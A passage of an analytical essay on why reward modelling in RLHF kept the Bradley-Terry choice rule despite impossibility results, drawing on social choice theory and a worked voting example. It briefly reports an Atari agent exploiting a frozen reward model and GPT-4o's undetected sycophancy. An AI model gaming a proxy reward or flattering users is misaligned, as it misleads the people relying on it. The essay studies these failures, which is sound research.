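Another reviewer was more enthusiastic but thought half the paper was old, because the regret bound came from Everitt and colleagues and adapting it seemed a small step. This reviewer thought the argument about simplicity was the new and important part, and raised the score after Armstrong and Mindermann explained their assumptions. That argument has little relevance for someone who trains a reward model, since nobody chooses the Bradley-Terry formula by searching for the shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour.

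The complaint about missing solutions also seems fair. Armstrong and Mindermann left most of the work on normative assumptions for later, so a developer who accepted their proof would still have had to choose a formula. Later work did offer methods, but these haven't displaced the standard formula either. Shah told Filan that learning people's biases in the gridworld experiment had helped only a little compared with the standard model. A developer who read that result could sensibly have kept the simpler method.

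### Patches and prices

Some changes in reward modelling followed bad experimental results. In one experiment that Leike and colleagues reproduce, researchers stopped updating a reward model for an Atari game and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its real score in the game collapsed. Christiano and colleagues had already found that they could prevent such failures by collecting new comparisons while the agent was learning. Researchers didn't need a theory of human irrationality to discover the problem or to fix it.

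Such errors are easy to find in games, because games have a score that the reward model is not given. Across nine Atari games, the learned rewards tracked the real score well in some, such as Beamrider, and poorly in others, such as Breakout. Chatbots have no such score, which is why OpenAI's tests missed the sycophancy in GPT-4o. Testing can therefore explain why developers felt little need for the theorem, but it protected them less as they moved from games to chatbots.

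Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind adopted the simple choice rule in 2017, years before either company had a chatbot to sell, so commercial pressure can't explain where it came from. But efficiency mattered from the beginning. Christiano and colleagues wanted to use as little human time as possible, and needed feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. Leike and colleagues argued that if aligned agents cost more or perform worse than unaligned ones, people will have an incentive to build the unaligned ones. A method that needs several kinds of evidence about each annotator is at a disadvantage even in a laboratory that sells nothing.

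### A parallel case: how to combine votes

Social choice theory, a branch of economics that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, has its own impossibility theorems. They are a useful comparison because they apply even to immediate, minor preferences, such as preferences among three answers to a question about pasta. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. Two of these are that the group must rank A above B if everyone does, and that no single person always gets their way.

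*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applied Arrow's theorem and a theorem by Amartya Sen to RLHF. Sen's theorem implies that a rule that works for all possible preferences and respects every unanimous preference can guarantee at most one person control over their own private matters.

If developers ignored Armstrong and Mindermann because their theorem seemed to be about ambitious learning, results that plainly cover narrow learning should have changed practice more. Those results did attract a burst of research. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) cites nine independent papers connecting social choice with RLHF that appeared between September 2023 and May 2024, while it was in progress. Their effect on practice is harder to find. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists several alternatives to the usual way of pooling annotators' votes and describes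 some of their links to social choice as "preprint-level rather than settled practice".

Some practitioners hadn't heard of the field. In Interconnects' *reinventing llm alignment*, an RLHF researcher admits having had "no idea" that whole subfields of economics dealt with these problems, and says a workshop on them in December 2023 was humbling. Arrow's theorem was by then more than 70 years old. Unfamiliarity may also explain why many developers never used Armstrong and Mindermann's result, but not why Leike and colleagues gave it so little space.

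### How RLHF gets round the voting problem

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works so well when it fails most of the standard tests for a voting rule. According to one of these tests, if a majority prefers one option to each of the others, the rule should put that option, called the Condorcet winner, first.

Suppose five annotators compare three answers. Three of them rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both rivals by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner. But when every annotator votes on every pair, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks the answers by their average share of the vote, which amounts to an old voting rule called the Borda count:

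| Answer | Share against the other two | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 1.2 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 1.4 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 0.4 | 0 |

The reward model ranks B first because every annotator prefers it to C, even though most prefer A to B and none are careless or biased.

Xiao and colleagues show that the problem disappears if exactly one person labels each pair. Every recorded comparison is then unanimous, and if one answer wins all its comparisons, the fitted reward model ranks it first. They consider this assumption realistic, since a second opinion on every pair would double the cost of labelling. When developers collect several opinions, Xiao and colleagues recommend taking a majority vote on each pair before training. In the example, A then wins two comparisons, B one and C none, so A comes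 first.

The result about single labels guarantees less than it seems to, because it protects only the winner of the recorded votes. Suppose we draw one of the five annotators at random for each pair. A wins both its comparisons 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). B wins both of its comparisons 40% of the time, because it always beats C and beats A in two draws out of five. In the remaining 24% of cases, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the reward model scores them all equally. A is therefore less likely than B to come first, even though most annotators would choose A. If the same choice comes up in thousands of similar prompts and the reward model treats them alike, the votes add up to the original proportions and B comes first again.

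Unanimity among principles doesn't guarantee the right ranking either. Hollender and Kraiczy treat each written principle as a voter, and start from an earlier proof that a simple reward model can score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less toxic. When the principles often disagree, training discourages large differences in reward. The model then uses its limited range on the most common and largest contrasts, and can get a small, rare one wrong even when every principle agrees about it. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that somewhat more flexible models can fail in the same way, and that choosing the comparisons carefully can prevent the failure under idealised conditions.

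RLHF may pass some of the standard tests because labelling is expensive. Xiao and colleagues call this "largely incidental". They offer their theorem as an explanation for RLHF's success, but it shows only that RLHF can pass certain tests, and passing them may have little to do with why people like the resulting chatbots.

The mild assumption that helps here doesn't address Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, because all of this work assumes that each vote correctly reports the voter's preferences and studies how to combine those reports. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) also identifies differences between elections and RLHF that affect how the voting theorems carry over, so the comparison between the two cases is only rough.

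### Which explanation fits best?

The best-supported explanation is that researchers asked people directly and had no better method to switch to. The researchers who knew the theorem best give the first reason, and a reviewer predicted the second before the paper appeared at the conference. Testing then led to fixes for the standard method's most visible failures, which kept it in use, and the cost of labelling discouraged more elaborate models of annotators.

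Narrowness helped less directly than the explanatory claim suggests. Short clips and simple tasks made it reasonable to trust people's answers, so the first experiments worked and others copied them. But developers kept the same choice rule when they moved from backflips to almost any subject a user might raise. If they had trusted the rule because the tasks were narrow, they should have reconsidered it then.

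This conclusion rests mostly on what researchers published, which may not show why they made their decisions. A team that tried to model annotators' biases, saw no improvement and gave up would probably have published nothing. Interviews with the people who built the early reward models, or internal records of the methods they rejected, would be much better evidence than citations.

Future practice could also help distinguish between the explanations. Developers now train agents for tasks that last days, where people's immediate judgements are a poorer guide to what they want. If the theorem seemed irrelevant because earlier tasks were narrow, developers of these agents should start to build explicit models of human error. If developers mainly trusted that they could ask people what they want, they will work on better questions and on assistants that help people answer them, as Leike and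 colleagues proposed in 2018.
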